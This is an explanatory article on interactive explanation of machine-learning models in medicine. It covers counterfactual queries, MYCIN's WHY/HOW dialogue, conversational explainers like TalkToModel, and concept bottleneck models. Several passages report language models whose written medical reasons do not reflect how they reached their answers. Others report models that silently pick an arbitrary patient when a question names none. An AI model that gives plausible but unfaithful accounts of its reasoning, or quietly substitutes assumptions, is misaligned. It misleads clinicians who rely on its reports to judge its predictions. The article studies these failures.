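# Interactive explanation of machine-learning models in medicine

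## What it means to question a medical model

A prediction model in medicine is software that takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood results or an X-ray image, and returns a number or a label, for example a 12% risk of readmission or a probable fracture. With machine learning, developers fit the model's formula to the records of past patients rather than writing it by hand, and the result may have five terms or many millions. The software is decision support when a hospital shows its output to a clinician, who then makes the decision.

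Suppose a hospital runs a model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model adds up log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the patient has sepsis divided by the chance that the patient does not. Every patient starts at −4. High lactate in the blood adds 1, low blood pressure adds 1.5, fast breathing adds 1 and age over 70 adds 0.5. The software converts the total, L, into a risk using the formula 1/(1 + e^−L). A patient with none of the four findings has a risk of just under 2%. A patient with all four has a total of 0 and a risk of 50%. The software sends an alert when the risk reaches 30%, which corresponds to a total of about −0.85.

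A person can work out by hand why this alert went off, but can't do the same for a neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums. Most of the models that analyze scans or free text are neural networks. Researchers have therefore developed separate methods that compute an explanation of a prediction after the model has made it, called a post-hoc explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (González-Alday, García-Cuesta and colleagues, 2023) contrasts such explanations with models that a person can read directly, such as decision trees or simple statistical formulas.

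Many post-hoc methods return a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. LIME, among the most widely used, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation, but *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a stand-in like this formula may not truthfully explain the original model. SHAP, the other common method, computes its attributions using Shapley values from game theory.

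A static explanation, usually a bar chart of attributions beside an alert, appears once in a fixed form, and the user cannot reply to it. In an interactive explanation, the user's question or correction determines what the system shows or does next. For example, the user can enter a normal lactate value and get a new risk estimate. Scrolling through a ready-made list of reasons is not interactive in this sense, because the user asks and corrects nothing.

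### Four places where a person can enter the loop

Engineers say a human is in the loop when a person's input changes the output for a case, the model itself or the final decision. These are very different kinds of power, and the sepsis model helps to distinguish them. For example, a 74-year-old woman might have all four findings, a risk of 50% and an alert on the screen.

Her doctor can ask what the risk would be if her lactate were normal. The sum would fall to −1 and the risk to 27%, below the alert threshold. An altered input like this one, which leads to a different output, is called a counterfactual. Asking this doesn't change the patient's actual score, which stays at 50%, so it counts as human-in-the-loop only if the answer changes what the doctor does next. Conversational systems let users ask this kind of question in ordinary language.

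The doctor can also correct a finding for this one patient. Suppose a nurse sees that the blood-pressure cuff was loose, repeats the measurement and gets a normal value. Removing the 1.5 points lowers the predicted risk to 18%, and the alert disappears. The formula is unchanged, so the next patient with low blood pressure will still get 1.5 points. Some image models allow similar corrections. They first predict clinically named findings, or concepts, such as a bone spur, and then derive the diagnosis from them. A radiologist can overrule the bone spur and have the model recompute the diagnosis.

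Changing the model is a bigger step than correcting one patient's record, because a mistake can harm patient after patient until someone finds it. Suppose the hospital's lung specialists notice that fast breathing sets off false alerts in patients who always breathe fast, and the developers cut its weight from 1 to 0.5. With her original blood pressure, the woman's risk is now 38%. Everyone else who breathes fast also gets a lower score, including those who have sepsis.

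Finally, the doctor decides to hold off on antibiotics while she repeats the tests, because she knows that the woman had a seizure ten minutes ago, which can raise both lactate and breathing rate. The model's output is still 50%. If doctors override a hundred such alerts and nobody tells the developers why, the model will keep producing the same alert for similar patients.

Studies of this fourth kind of input need to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a clinician's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the clinician does with the system's advice, which they measure by the clinician's decisions. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The best-known failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, or to miss what the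 machine did not flag. Experiments with clinicians are needed to test whether questioning a model improves reliance, since clinicians may like a system better without making better decisions.

### A right answer with the wrong reason

The model has no input for temperature or white-cell count, so setting both to normal would leave the 74-year-old's predicted risk at exactly 50%. Suppose her alert nevertheless came with the explanation "High risk because of fever and a raised white-cell count." A clinician would accept it without question, because she has both signs and does have sepsis.

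The sentence is plausible, meaning that it sounds right to a clinician, but it is not faithful, because it does not match what the model computes. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. "Age over 70 added 0.5" matches the model's computation, but a geriatrician might think it a poor reason. The unfaithful sentence causes harm later, when the doctor wrongly assumes that the software will be less sensitive for a septic patient without a fever, or that it has taken a child's fever into account.

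Because large language models routinely write fluent reasons for their medical answers, reasons that don't reflect how a model reached its answer have become a practical problem. A reader cannot detect this problem by checking whether the reasons are medically correct. As *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, an answer can be complete and correct even if the stated reasoning did not cause it, so a test has to remove a reason and see what happens to the output. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes such a test on three commercial language models in two medical reasoning tasks. It removed elements mentioned in the written reasoning, checked whether the predictions changed accordingly, and reports systematic patterns of unfaithfulness.

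A correct answer does not show that a model's explanation reflects how it reached that answer, either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) covers 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination and finds that correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. It compares the model to a student who has memorised that sudden confusion in the elderly is usually delirium and scores well without reasoning about the patient. The study used exam questions rather than real patients, and it does not show how often clinicians would be misled.

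Removal tests can be misread. Removing the woman's age lowers her risk from 50% to 38%, which is still above the alert threshold. If the test measured only whether the alert disappeared, age would be classed as a reason the model did not use, even though it contributed half a point. This is one argument for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, as the computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg proposed in 2020.

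### WHY and HOW in the 1970s

Physicians could question a medical program half a century ago. MYCIN, built at Stanford University to help physicians choose antibiotics for serious infections, stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. One rule concluded that an organism was probably *Neisseria* if it was round and stained gram-negative in a standard laboratory test. Each conclusion had a certainty factor, 0.8 in this rule, which indicated how strongly to believe it if the conditions definitely held.

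*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a MYCIN consultation about an unidentified organism. Question 15 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the physician typed WHY. MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply, Rule 37, and separated the conditions already settled from those still open. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection also came from outside the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the physician typed WHY again, MYCIN gave the next goal in the chain, which was to use the family to help determine the exact organism.

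The physician then used HOW 1.3 to ask what supported the numbered line about oxygen. The reply cited Rule 27, which had given 0.8 to growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 to growth only without it. For HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, the reply was "You said so", with the number of the question where the physician had entered that information.

MYCIN produced these replies from its own reasoning process. During a consultation it built a "history tree", in which each node held a goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded or failed. MYCIN answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down. The rules used a vocabulary of only 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English, so the program could translate any rule it had just applied for the physician to read.

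A neural network has no comparable rules to print. An engineer can log every multiplication it performs for one patient, but the logged numbers belong to units that nobody gave a clinical meaning, so no entry corresponds to a rule like MYCIN's Rule 37. A post-hoc method can estimate which inputs mattered, and a language model can answer "why?" with a paragraph, but the estimate comes from a separate calculation and the paragraph is another output of the network. Either may be faithful to the network's computation, but someone has to check, which was hardly necessary for MYCIN's rule citations.

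Physicians could also repair the rules. Davis's *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* reproduces a session from December 1975 with TEIRESIAS, a program that let a medical expert debug MYCIN without writing code. MYCIN had listed *Pseudomonas* as a likely cause of a blood infection. The expert rejected that and named two other bacteria that MYCIN had missed. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule that had led to *Pseudomonas*, which applied only because the organism's family was unknown. Asked whether the family should have been known, the expert said yes and gave it as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then showed the two rules that might have established the family and the condition on which each had failed. The expert judged both rules correct, which meant that a rule was missing, so he typed one in.

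The program wrongly translated two lines of his first version into four conditions, which he corrected in an editor. It also suggested adding a condition about where the organism entered the body, since most rules about an organism's family include one. The finished Rule 383 gave 0.8 to Enterobacteriaceae if the infection was a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the organism had entered through the gut. When TEIRESIAS reran the case, *Pseudomonas* was gone and both missing bacteria appeared, because the newly established family had blocked one rule and allowed another to succeed.

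The session is impressive, but Davis created the fault himself by deleting an existing rule, so the trace demonstrates the mechanism without showing how often practising doctors would find real faults with it. Turning expert knowledge into rules and keeping them current was also slow. González-Alday and colleagues identify this as the bottleneck that shifted interest from rule-based systems to models fitted to data.

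MYCIN's explanations had a gap of their own, which Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, ran into when he tried to teach medical students from the rules. One of them stated that a patient under eight should not get the antibiotic tetracycline. MYCIN could cite the rule. It could not give the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, because nobody had put that into the program. The experts had written down the conclusion and left out the argument for it. (When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they very often could not do so either.)

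An explanation of the model differs from a medical justification of the decision. "High lactate added 1" fully explains that part of the sepsis score, but a doctor who asks why lactate should count wants a physiological reason or evidence from past patients, and the formula contains neither. Conversely, a positive blood culture may conclusively justify antibiotics even though it played no part in the alert. A colleague who is asked "why?" will usually give both kinds of answer together, which is perhaps why people expect both from software.

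### What clinicians have asked for

Physicians have wanted computers to explain their medical advice since at least the early 1980s. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to +2. Explaining its diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked first of 15 items, with an average rating of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, so on average the physicians did not consider it a requirement. The sample leaned towards physicians interested in the subject, since 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing and the other 61 were the 41% who returned a mailed questionnaire.

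For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care staff had to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not thought was at risk of one. The emergency staff got a high-risk score for a patient who looked well. The clinicians wanted explanations mainly so that they could justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They asked which variables had driven the prediction, how certain it was, and what change in the patient's condition had led to it. They would accept a model that was less accurate in places if it was clear why. One senior emergency doctor said that if the model departed from the clinical protocol for no known reason, "we are going to be nervous". By contrast, another senior clinician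 assumed that if something was on a computer, somebody had already worked it out.

Some of what the clinicians did not want is directly relevant to interactive explanation. They saw little value in being shown similar past patients when time was short, though they thought it could help in working out a diagnosis. Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals, too, would only add to the mental load in intensive care, where clinicians have very little time to act. The study included only ten people from one hospital, most of them already familiar with machine learning, so it cannot establish what clinicians in general need, but the objection about time is hard to dismiss.

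For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors who were also researchers and 12 policy researchers, all of whom already used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Twenty-five of the 26 disliked being unable to converse with an explanation, 24 wanted to be able to follow up, and 23 wanted to ask their own questions. According to the paper, 24 brought up interactive dialogue before the interviewers did. They wanted to treat the model as "another colleague" whom they could hold to account by asking why.

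They also worried about being misled. Twenty-four complained that they could not tell how accurate an explanation was, and 24 wanted a dialogue system to report its accuracy. They had reason to worry, because only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood the inner workings of any other method.

The two sets of interviews conflict less than they seem to, because a doctor-researcher studying a model at a desk has time for follow-up questions that a doctor at the bedside of a patient close to cardiac arrest does not. Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes (2025), in *Explainable AI in medicine*, reach a similar view using a hypothetical stroke case. While the patient is on the way to treatment, a short phrase may be the only explanation anyone can use, and fuller explanations can wait until the patient is on the ward. They consider current methods too inflexible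 to adapt explanations in this way, and genuine dialogue between clinicians and software further off. Their paper is a conceptual roadmap, and the interviews record what people said they would like. The Toronto clinicians were responding to hypothetical tools, and Lakkaraju and colleagues were asking about a kind of system they had so far only sketched.

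## Asking a model why and what if

A clinician can ask a prediction model two kinds of hypothetical question. In a what-if query, she picks a change to the patient's data and the software returns the new prediction. In a counterfactual query, she names the prediction she would like to see instead, usually "no alert", and the software searches for a small change to the data that produces it. Somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as small. The search may take thousands of runs of the model, while a what-if query takes only one.

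Write x for the patient's data, x′ for an altered copy, f for the model's predicted risk and d(x, x′) for the distance between the two records. For the sepsis model, which sends an alert at 30%, the search is then:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ for which f(x′) < 30%

The simplest distance measure counts how many findings have changed. For the 74-year-old woman, normal blood pressure would lower her risk to 18% and normal lactate would lower it to 27%. Either change would cancel the alert, and so would normal breathing, which has the same weight as lactate. If she were under 70, her risk would still be 38% and the alert would remain. Three counterfactuals are therefore tied at a distance of one, so the software must show them all or choose among them.

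If d instead counts the points taken off the total, the distance is 1 for changing lactate or breathing and 1.5 for changing blood pressure. Blood pressure then no longer ties for closest, even though changing it lowers the risk most. The developers' choice of d therefore partly determines which counterfactual a doctor sees when only one is shown. Age appears in none of the three counterfactuals, although a feature attribution would assign it half a point.

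### A lower score is not a treatment effect

The doctor can't use these numbers to predict what treatment would do. Suppose she gives the woman a drug that raises her blood pressure. Once the pressure is normal, the software subtracts 1.5 points and lowers its estimate of her risk to 18%, but the drug has done nothing to the infection. The developers fitted the weights to past patients, among whom those with normal blood pressure had sepsis less often, and the 18% is an estimate for patients like those. To find out what the drug does for septic patients, researchers have to compare treated patients with untreated ones, ideally in a trial.

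Users easily mistake a change in the predicted risk for a change in the patient's actual risk. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) tested a dashboard on which healthcare workers could change a patient's values and see how the predicted risk changed. One participant liked being able to show patients "if they have lower blood sugar, then what will happen", but the dashboard can only show what would happen to the score. Some designers rely on this confusion. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a diabetes interface that displays the factors behind a user's predicted risk, partly in the hope that seeing a strong association will motivate people to change their behaviour. Losing weight may well be good advice, but the evidence for it comes from studies of people who lost weight,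 and changing the weight entered into a fitted model adds nothing to that evidence.

Changing one input and leaving the rest alone can also describe a patient who could not exist. For example, a model might take peak and mean blood pressure as separate inputs. If a patient has a peak of 120 and a mean of 85, and a user lowers the peak to 80, the mean is now higher than the peak. The model still returns a risk, but there is no reason to believe it, because no patient in the training data looked like this.

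Automatic searches have the same problem. Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction*, report that an earlier system sometimes proposed changing a patient's age, and that it proposed cutting a patient's body mass index from 37 to 21, which for most people means losing over 40% of their weight. Their own software discards changes to fixed characteristics and breaks large changes into smaller steps, each labelled by how feasible it is under medical guidelines. This makes the suggestions more realistic, but they are still not predictions about treatment.

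### From a typed question to a computed answer

Sliders and search buttons help only users who know which one answers their question. A conversational system accepts the question in ordinary language, translates it into a command, runs the command on the model and displays the result. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind for models that work on tables of data, and described it in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. Three of them had worked on the interviews in which doctors asked for dialogue.

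Suppose a user asks TalkToModel how lowering glucose by ten would change the chance of diabetes for men over twenty. Its language model translates the question into operations from a fixed list. Here, they would select the men over twenty, subtract ten from their glucose and compute the predicted probabilities. A grammar defines the permitted operations and feature names, and the software blocks any output that violates it, so the command will always run, though it may be the wrong one. TalkToModel executes the command and puts the numbers into a prewritten sentence. Users can follow up with "what if you increased it instead?" because one operation retrieves the group they last asked about.

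"Why" takes more work, because attribution methods differ and the system has to choose one. Of the 26 practitioners whom Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed, 17 wanted the software to make that choice for them. TalkToModel runs LIME with four different settings and SHAP once, then tests all five explanations. For each one, it takes the features that the explanation ranks highest, adds a little random noise to them and measures how far the prediction moves:

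score = average of |f(x) − f(x + noise on the top-ranked features)|

It does this for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half the features, and adds up the scores. Disturbing the features that matter should change the prediction most, so it chooses the explanation with the highest total. That explanation is only the best of five and could still describe the model poorly. Users don't see the other four unless they ask for a particular method.

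TalkToModel most often fails when translating a user's question into a command. For the test on diabetes data, crowd workers reworded questions the researchers had written, which left 190 questions after quality checks. The best parser produced the exact command for 76.8% of them. Its accuracy was 84.4% when the combination of operations had appeared in its training data and 51.2% when the combination was new.

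Clinicians' own questions are probably harder than scripted ones. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) logged healthcare professionals searching a database of patient records in ordinary language. The system asked for clarification after 40 of 161 freely worded questions (24.8%) but only 1 of 56 scripted ones. Nearly two-thirds of these exchanges depended on clinical or database knowledge, such as which patients belonged in a group or how to define a measure. Most took one round to resolve.

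Searching records and explaining a model are different tasks, but both start by translating the user's question, and a what-if question is just as easy to misunderstand as a search request. "What if her pressure were normal?" could refer to her peak or her mean pressure, and "normal" could mean normal for her age or normal for her. If the system picks a meaning without checking with the user, it may correctly answer a different question from the one the user meant.

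Slack and colleagues also had 45 healthcare workers, including doctors, pharmacists, project managers and medical scribes, answer questions about a diabetes model, once with TalkToModel and once with a point-and-click dashboard. Of the questions they completed, they got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. Two questions about the top features behind an individual prediction accounted for nearly half of their mistakes on the dashboard. The advantage is large, but participants could look up the answer to every question, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one prediction, and they didn't have to make any decisions about a patient.

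### A language model that never sees the result

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, October 2026) describes a newer design, the Explainability Assistant, which uses a general-purpose language model to translate the user's question into function calls. The developers supply descriptions of 20 functions, and the language model replies with the ones to run. When a user asks what the classifier predicted for patient 42 and which features contributed most, it returns `predict(patient_id=42)` and `feature_importance_patient(patient_id=42)`, along with a sentence about what it is going to do. A separate server runs the functions and shows the results in fixed templates, without passing those results to the language model.

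It therefore cannot misstate or invent a result. The user can also read the list of functions to see whether the system has misunderstood the question. Patient records stay on the server, but any patient history the doctor types into a question leaves the hospital and goes to the company that runs the language model. The main advance over TalkToModel, which also filled in templates, is in the translation. Slack and colleagues had to train their parser on tens of thousands of made-up questions for each new dataset, whereas Barbu and colleagues only write new descriptions.

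The drawback is that the language model can't detect from an odd result that it has called the wrong function. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 conversational turns. The models got both the functions and their details right in 72.0% to 89.8% of turns. When a question named no patient, two of the models, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without indicating it, so a doctor could read a faithful explanation of the wrong patient's prediction.

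Some models also answered questions about treatment or prognosis by running explanation functions on the patient's data, which encourages people to mistake a change in the patient's score for the effect of a treatment. A version of Google's Gemma 4 consistently declined such requests and performed best overall. For practical reasons, mainly stability, the researchers instead ran their user study with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had correctly handled only 2 of the 15 test requests that conflicted with the earlier conversation.

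### Five people, one classifier, two interfaces

The user study by Barbu and colleagues is unusually well designed for isolating the effect of conversation, but it is very small. They recruited ten people and excluded five because their questionnaires showed signs of AI-written answers or other misconduct motivated by the 25-euro payment. The remaining five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student, and students of public health and physiotherapy.

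All five participants used both the Explainability Assistant and a dashboard, in an order that varied between them. Both tools used the same decision tree, which predicted heart disease and was right for 80% of 60 test patients. They also offered the same explanation methods: SHAP, what-if queries and DiCE, a standard program that searches for counterfactuals. The researchers restricted DiCE to values within each feature's range in the training data. This rules out a cholesterol of zero, but it would not rule out a mean blood pressure higher than the peak blood pressure, because each value can still be within its own range.

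Each participant answered six questions per interface, online and unsupervised. With both interfaces, everyone correctly reported a patient's prediction and the effect of one hypothetical change. The answers differed most clearly when participants had to name the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the chat, four of the five correctly named resting blood pressure. With the dashboard, which showed local (single-patient) and global (all-patient) rankings in adjacent panels, all five named the top global feature instead. Two of them noticed the problem, and one wrote "Thalassemia? Or average of population? That's unclear for me".

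Five people are too few to estimate how common this mistake is, and Barbu and colleagues ran no statistical tests. The result is still more credible than it would be from five people alone, because Slack and colleagues found the same problem with 45 people and the same open-source dashboard. Clearer labels might fix the problem without any conversation.

The chat caused a different confusion. Asked to describe the model behind the predictions, one participant answered "gemini 3.1 flash lite", the language model that ran the conversation. The other four correctly described the decision tree. Someone who thinks that Gemini diagnosed the heart disease will judge the prediction by what they know of Gemini, which has no bearing on how often a small decision tree is wrong. The dashboard had no such extra layer to mistake for the classifier. (It isn't possible to compare error rates here, because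 the matching question on the dashboard asked about the dataset.)

The median participant rated the chat two points higher than the dashboard on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and understanding. Median ratings for trust and likelihood of future use were the same for both, and the participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces identically throughout. All three participants who gave follow-up interviews wanted a tool that combined them. Other complaints had little to do with the interfaces. One participant pointed out that family doctors in Estonia don't have one of the model's inputs, the number of major vessels visible on fluoroscopy, and that they measure cholesterol in different units.

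### Published evidence beside the prediction

Samimi and colleagues let the language model do more. Their software compares each question with those that TalkToModel supports. If it finds a close match, it sends the question to TalkToModel's parser, which triggers a calculation. It sends any other question to Claude Haiku, a commercial language model, along with the patient's values, the last three exchanges and the analysis on the screen, and Claude writes the reply. More questions get a useful answer, but calculated replies and replies written by Claude appear in the same chat window.

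The interface also shows published evidence for each risk factor, from references that the researchers checked by hand. One display compares the range of values that the medical literature gives for a feature with an "AI-observed range", the middle half of the values among patients who received the same prediction. Seventeen of the 30 participants said that the overlap between the two ranges increased their confidence. Perhaps they should have been more careful, since the researchers had tried wider ranges and chose the middle half partly because it lined up well with the medical ranges. The AI-observed range also describes only patients who received the same prediction, and even a feature that the model ignored would have one.

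The participants were 23 nurses, two physicians, two paramedics and three others, recruited through a website that pays people to take part in studies. They reported their own professions, but had to pass a test of diabetes knowledge. Twenty-nine said the chatbot helped them understand the system's explanations, and 28 said the evidence built trust (the paper's discussion section gives 29). Average trust rose from 3.37 on the first task to 3.88 on the last.

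These figures are weak evidence that the conversation helped, because the study did not compare it with another interface and trust may rise with familiarity alone. The researchers also excluded people who had asked far fewer questions than the rest, which would have removed anyone who found the chatbot useless and stopped asking. Samimi and colleagues describe the result as trust calibration, meaning that trust came closer to the level the system warranted. But the classifier was right for only 73.3% of its test patients, and the study did not measure whether participants trusted it less when it was wrong.

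When a user pressed a button, the chatbot turned each step of the counterfactual into an action with a deadline. Participants rated these recommendations highly for practical usefulness, but 26 of the 30 found them too generic, and one insisted that they account for psychological and economic barriers. A more basic problem is that the steps come from a model fitted to about 460 patient records, which contain no information about what happened when people changed their weight or glucose. Any support for the advice therefore has to come from the medical guidelines added to it.

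### When the language model makes the diagnosis

TalkToModel, the Explainability Assistant and Samimi's interface all explain a separate classifier, and they answer the "why" questions they support by running a calculation on it. When a doctor asks a large language model for a diagnosis and then for its reasons, the model gives them without such a calculation. In the tests in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* and *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, such reasons often did not reflect how the model had reached its answer, even when the answer was correct.

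A what-if query still works on such a model. The doctor can apply the researchers' removal test to one patient by deleting the fever from the case description and asking again in a new conversation, since the model might repeat its earlier answer in the old one. If the diagnosis stays the same, the model did not need the fever to reach it, even if the fever was prominent in the written reasons.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so if its diagnosis changes when the doctor removes a finding such as fever, the change may be due to chance. To check, the doctor would have to ask several times both with and without the finding. An unchanged diagnosis doesn't prove that the model ignored the fever, since a raised white-cell count might have been enough to support the same diagnosis. Even so, the doctor has observed the model's behaviour, whereas its written reasons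 are only a claim about that behaviour.

When the parser in Samimi's chatbot does not recognise a question, Claude Haiku answers it. Haiku can draw on the attributions on the screen, but it cannot run a new calculation on the classifier. A user who asks "why?" in an unusual way may therefore get a medically sound explanation of diabetes risk that has little to do with the classifier's prediction.

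### Two methods, two explanations

Even calculated explanations can contradict each other. In the sepsis model, low blood pressure added 1.5 points to the woman's total and her age added 0.5, so a method that removes one finding at a time ranks blood pressure higher. SHAP instead measures each contribution against an average patient. Suppose that in the comparison group, nine in ten patients have low blood pressure and one in ten is over 70. The average patient then has 1.35 points for blood pressure and 0.05 for age. SHAP therefore attributes only 0.15 points to the woman's blood pressure and 0.45 to her age, which now ranks higher. Both rankings are faithful to the formula, because the first shows how much each finding adds to her score and the second shows how much each one sets her apart from the average patient.

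Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed disagreements like this to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care. The software predicted up to eight hours ahead that a patient would trigger the hospital's early-warning score. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw the three main factors according to two methods. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that later set off the alarm first, and the second method did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed that vital sign but ranked it differently.

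The disagreement didn't much bother them. Most would examine the patient anyway and treat the explanation as one piece of information among many. One senior doctor said he could think of many cases where different evidence had led to the same conclusion. Six of the 14 put more trust in accurate predictions than in accurate explanations, and a senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

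They did, however, prefer some explanations to others, and these preferences followed their own clinical reasoning. A senior neonatal doctor favoured one method because "it fits with my ground truth", which is a judgement of plausibility. The study's standard has a similar weakness, since it treats an explanation as better when it names the vital sign that set off the alarm. The software made its prediction before the alarm and may have relied on something else, in which case the method that looked wrong could have been the faithful one.

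For both scenarios, Rahman and colleagues chose cases in which the software had correctly predicted deterioration, so a clinician who ignored both explanations and went to the bedside would have done the right thing. With a false alarm, one method's list might have led a doctor to dismiss the alert, while the other's might have led her to treat a patient who did not need it.

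## Correcting a model's findings for one patient

A radiologist may read "bone spur" in a post-hoc explanation and see no spur on the X-ray. She can dismiss the explanation, but she can't correct the prediction, because the network has no value for bone spurs that she could change. A concept bottleneck model has such a value. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived this older idea and showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into one.

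The model first uses a network g to turn the image x into a short list of named findings, or concepts, c = g(x). A second formula or network, f, then turns that list into a diagnosis, y = f(c). Since f never receives the image, the image can affect the diagnosis only through the findings, which form the bottleneck. To train the model, developers need images that experts have annotated with both the findings and the diagnosis. Once trained, the model needs only the image.

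If g gets a finding wrong, a clinician can overwrite it, and f then recomputes the diagnosis. Researchers call this a test-time intervention. As with the corrected blood pressure in the sepsis example, only that patient's result changes.

Suppose f estimates the chance of severe arthritis in a knee by adding up log-odds, as the sepsis model did. It starts at −3 and adds 2 for a narrowed joint space, 2.5 for a bone spur and 0.5 for calcium deposits, each multiplied by the probability that g assigns to the finding. For one X-ray, g returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5:

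−3 + (2 × 0.9) + (2.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.05

The predicted risk is 74%. The radiologist recognises the supposed spur as an artefact of the image and changes its value from 0.8 to 0. The total falls to −0.95 and the risk to 28%.

### Two findings per knee

Koh and colleagues tested the design on about 36,000 knee X-rays, with ten findings and a severity grade from 0 to 3. They measured root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical distance from the true grade, with large misses counting more. Without corrections, their concept bottleneck models had errors between 0.42 and 0.44, about the same as a standard network's 0.44.

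Software then simulated a radiologist by replacing the model's findings with the annotated ones, in the same order for every patient. Correcting two findings per knee cut the error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3.

That is a large improvement for two corrections, but radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the correct findings already give a model most of the information it needs. The annotations also came mostly from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues saw the result as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, and wrote that proving it would take more careful human studies.

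How much corrections improved a model's predictions depended on its training. When f had learned from the experts' annotations, its predictions were slightly worse without corrections but the best of all once every finding had been corrected. When f had learned from g's output, it had adapted to g's mistakes, so corrections helped less. One control model, which the researchers had trained mainly to predict the grade, with little weight on the findings, became slightly less accurate when they corrected its findings.

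### Correction by an oracle

In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) ran a similar simulation on cancer images. Annotating findings is expensive, so they trained models with expert findings for only 10% of the patients. For the rest, the models learned from figures on how often each finding occurs in benign and malignant cases. The researchers calculated those figures from the training patients' annotations, so a hospital would save work only if it already had such figures from another source.

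They report results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant case a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | AUC for the findings (average) | AUC for the diagnosis, uncorrected | AUC for the diagnosis, corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
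| Breast masses | 0.741 | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.787 | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 |
| Lung nodules | 0.642 | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 |

After correction, the model ranks the malignant case above the benign one in about 11 more of every 1,000 malignant-benign pairs for breast masses, and 139 more for lung nodules. These are gains in AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a case malignant, so we can't tell from them how many diagnoses changed.

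The model was worst at recognising the findings in lung nodules, which left more to correct. The way the nodules were labelled probably also increased the gains. "Malignant" meant that radiologists had given the nodule a high malignancy score, and most of the findings also came from radiologists' ratings. Giving the model the radiologists' findings should therefore help it predict their malignancy scores. The gains were much smaller on the mammography dataset, whose diagnoses were verified by pathology.

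An oracle in this kind of test is a simulated expert with access to the annotations. It replaces each of the model's wrong findings with the right value and never introduces an error. Ma and Gilhuijs acknowledge this and leave tests with radiologists to future work.

*NeRD* (2026) gives its simulated clinician an even bigger advantage. Its model writes out the findings for a skin lesion before diagnosing it. The experiment corrected findings only in the 73 cases where the model had the diagnosis and at least one finding wrong. Accuracy rose from 80.76% to 85.82%, with an average of 2.26 corrections per case. It could not have fallen, because the experiment changed no findings in correctly diagnosed cases. The paper compares this to clinicians reviewing flagged, high-risk cases, but in practice the flagged cases would include some that the model had diagnosed correctly.

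### Deletion shows something else

Researchers can also remove findings. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, using ultrasound scans for placenta accreta spectrum, a dangerous condition in which the placenta attaches too deeply to the womb. Their dataset has 671 scans, 45 possible findings and three levels of severity. They set every finding that scored above a chosen threshold to zero. The AUC fell from 86.67% to 84.14% with a threshold of 0.8, and to 70.21% with a threshold of 0.1, which removes nearly everything the model had detected.

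This is the removal test from the earlier studies of language models, applied to findings instead of written reasons. It shows that the diagnosis depends on the findings. It can't show that corrections help, because Yang and colleagues deleted both correct and incorrect findings. Some of the fall may have occurred because f was never trained on scans with so few findings.

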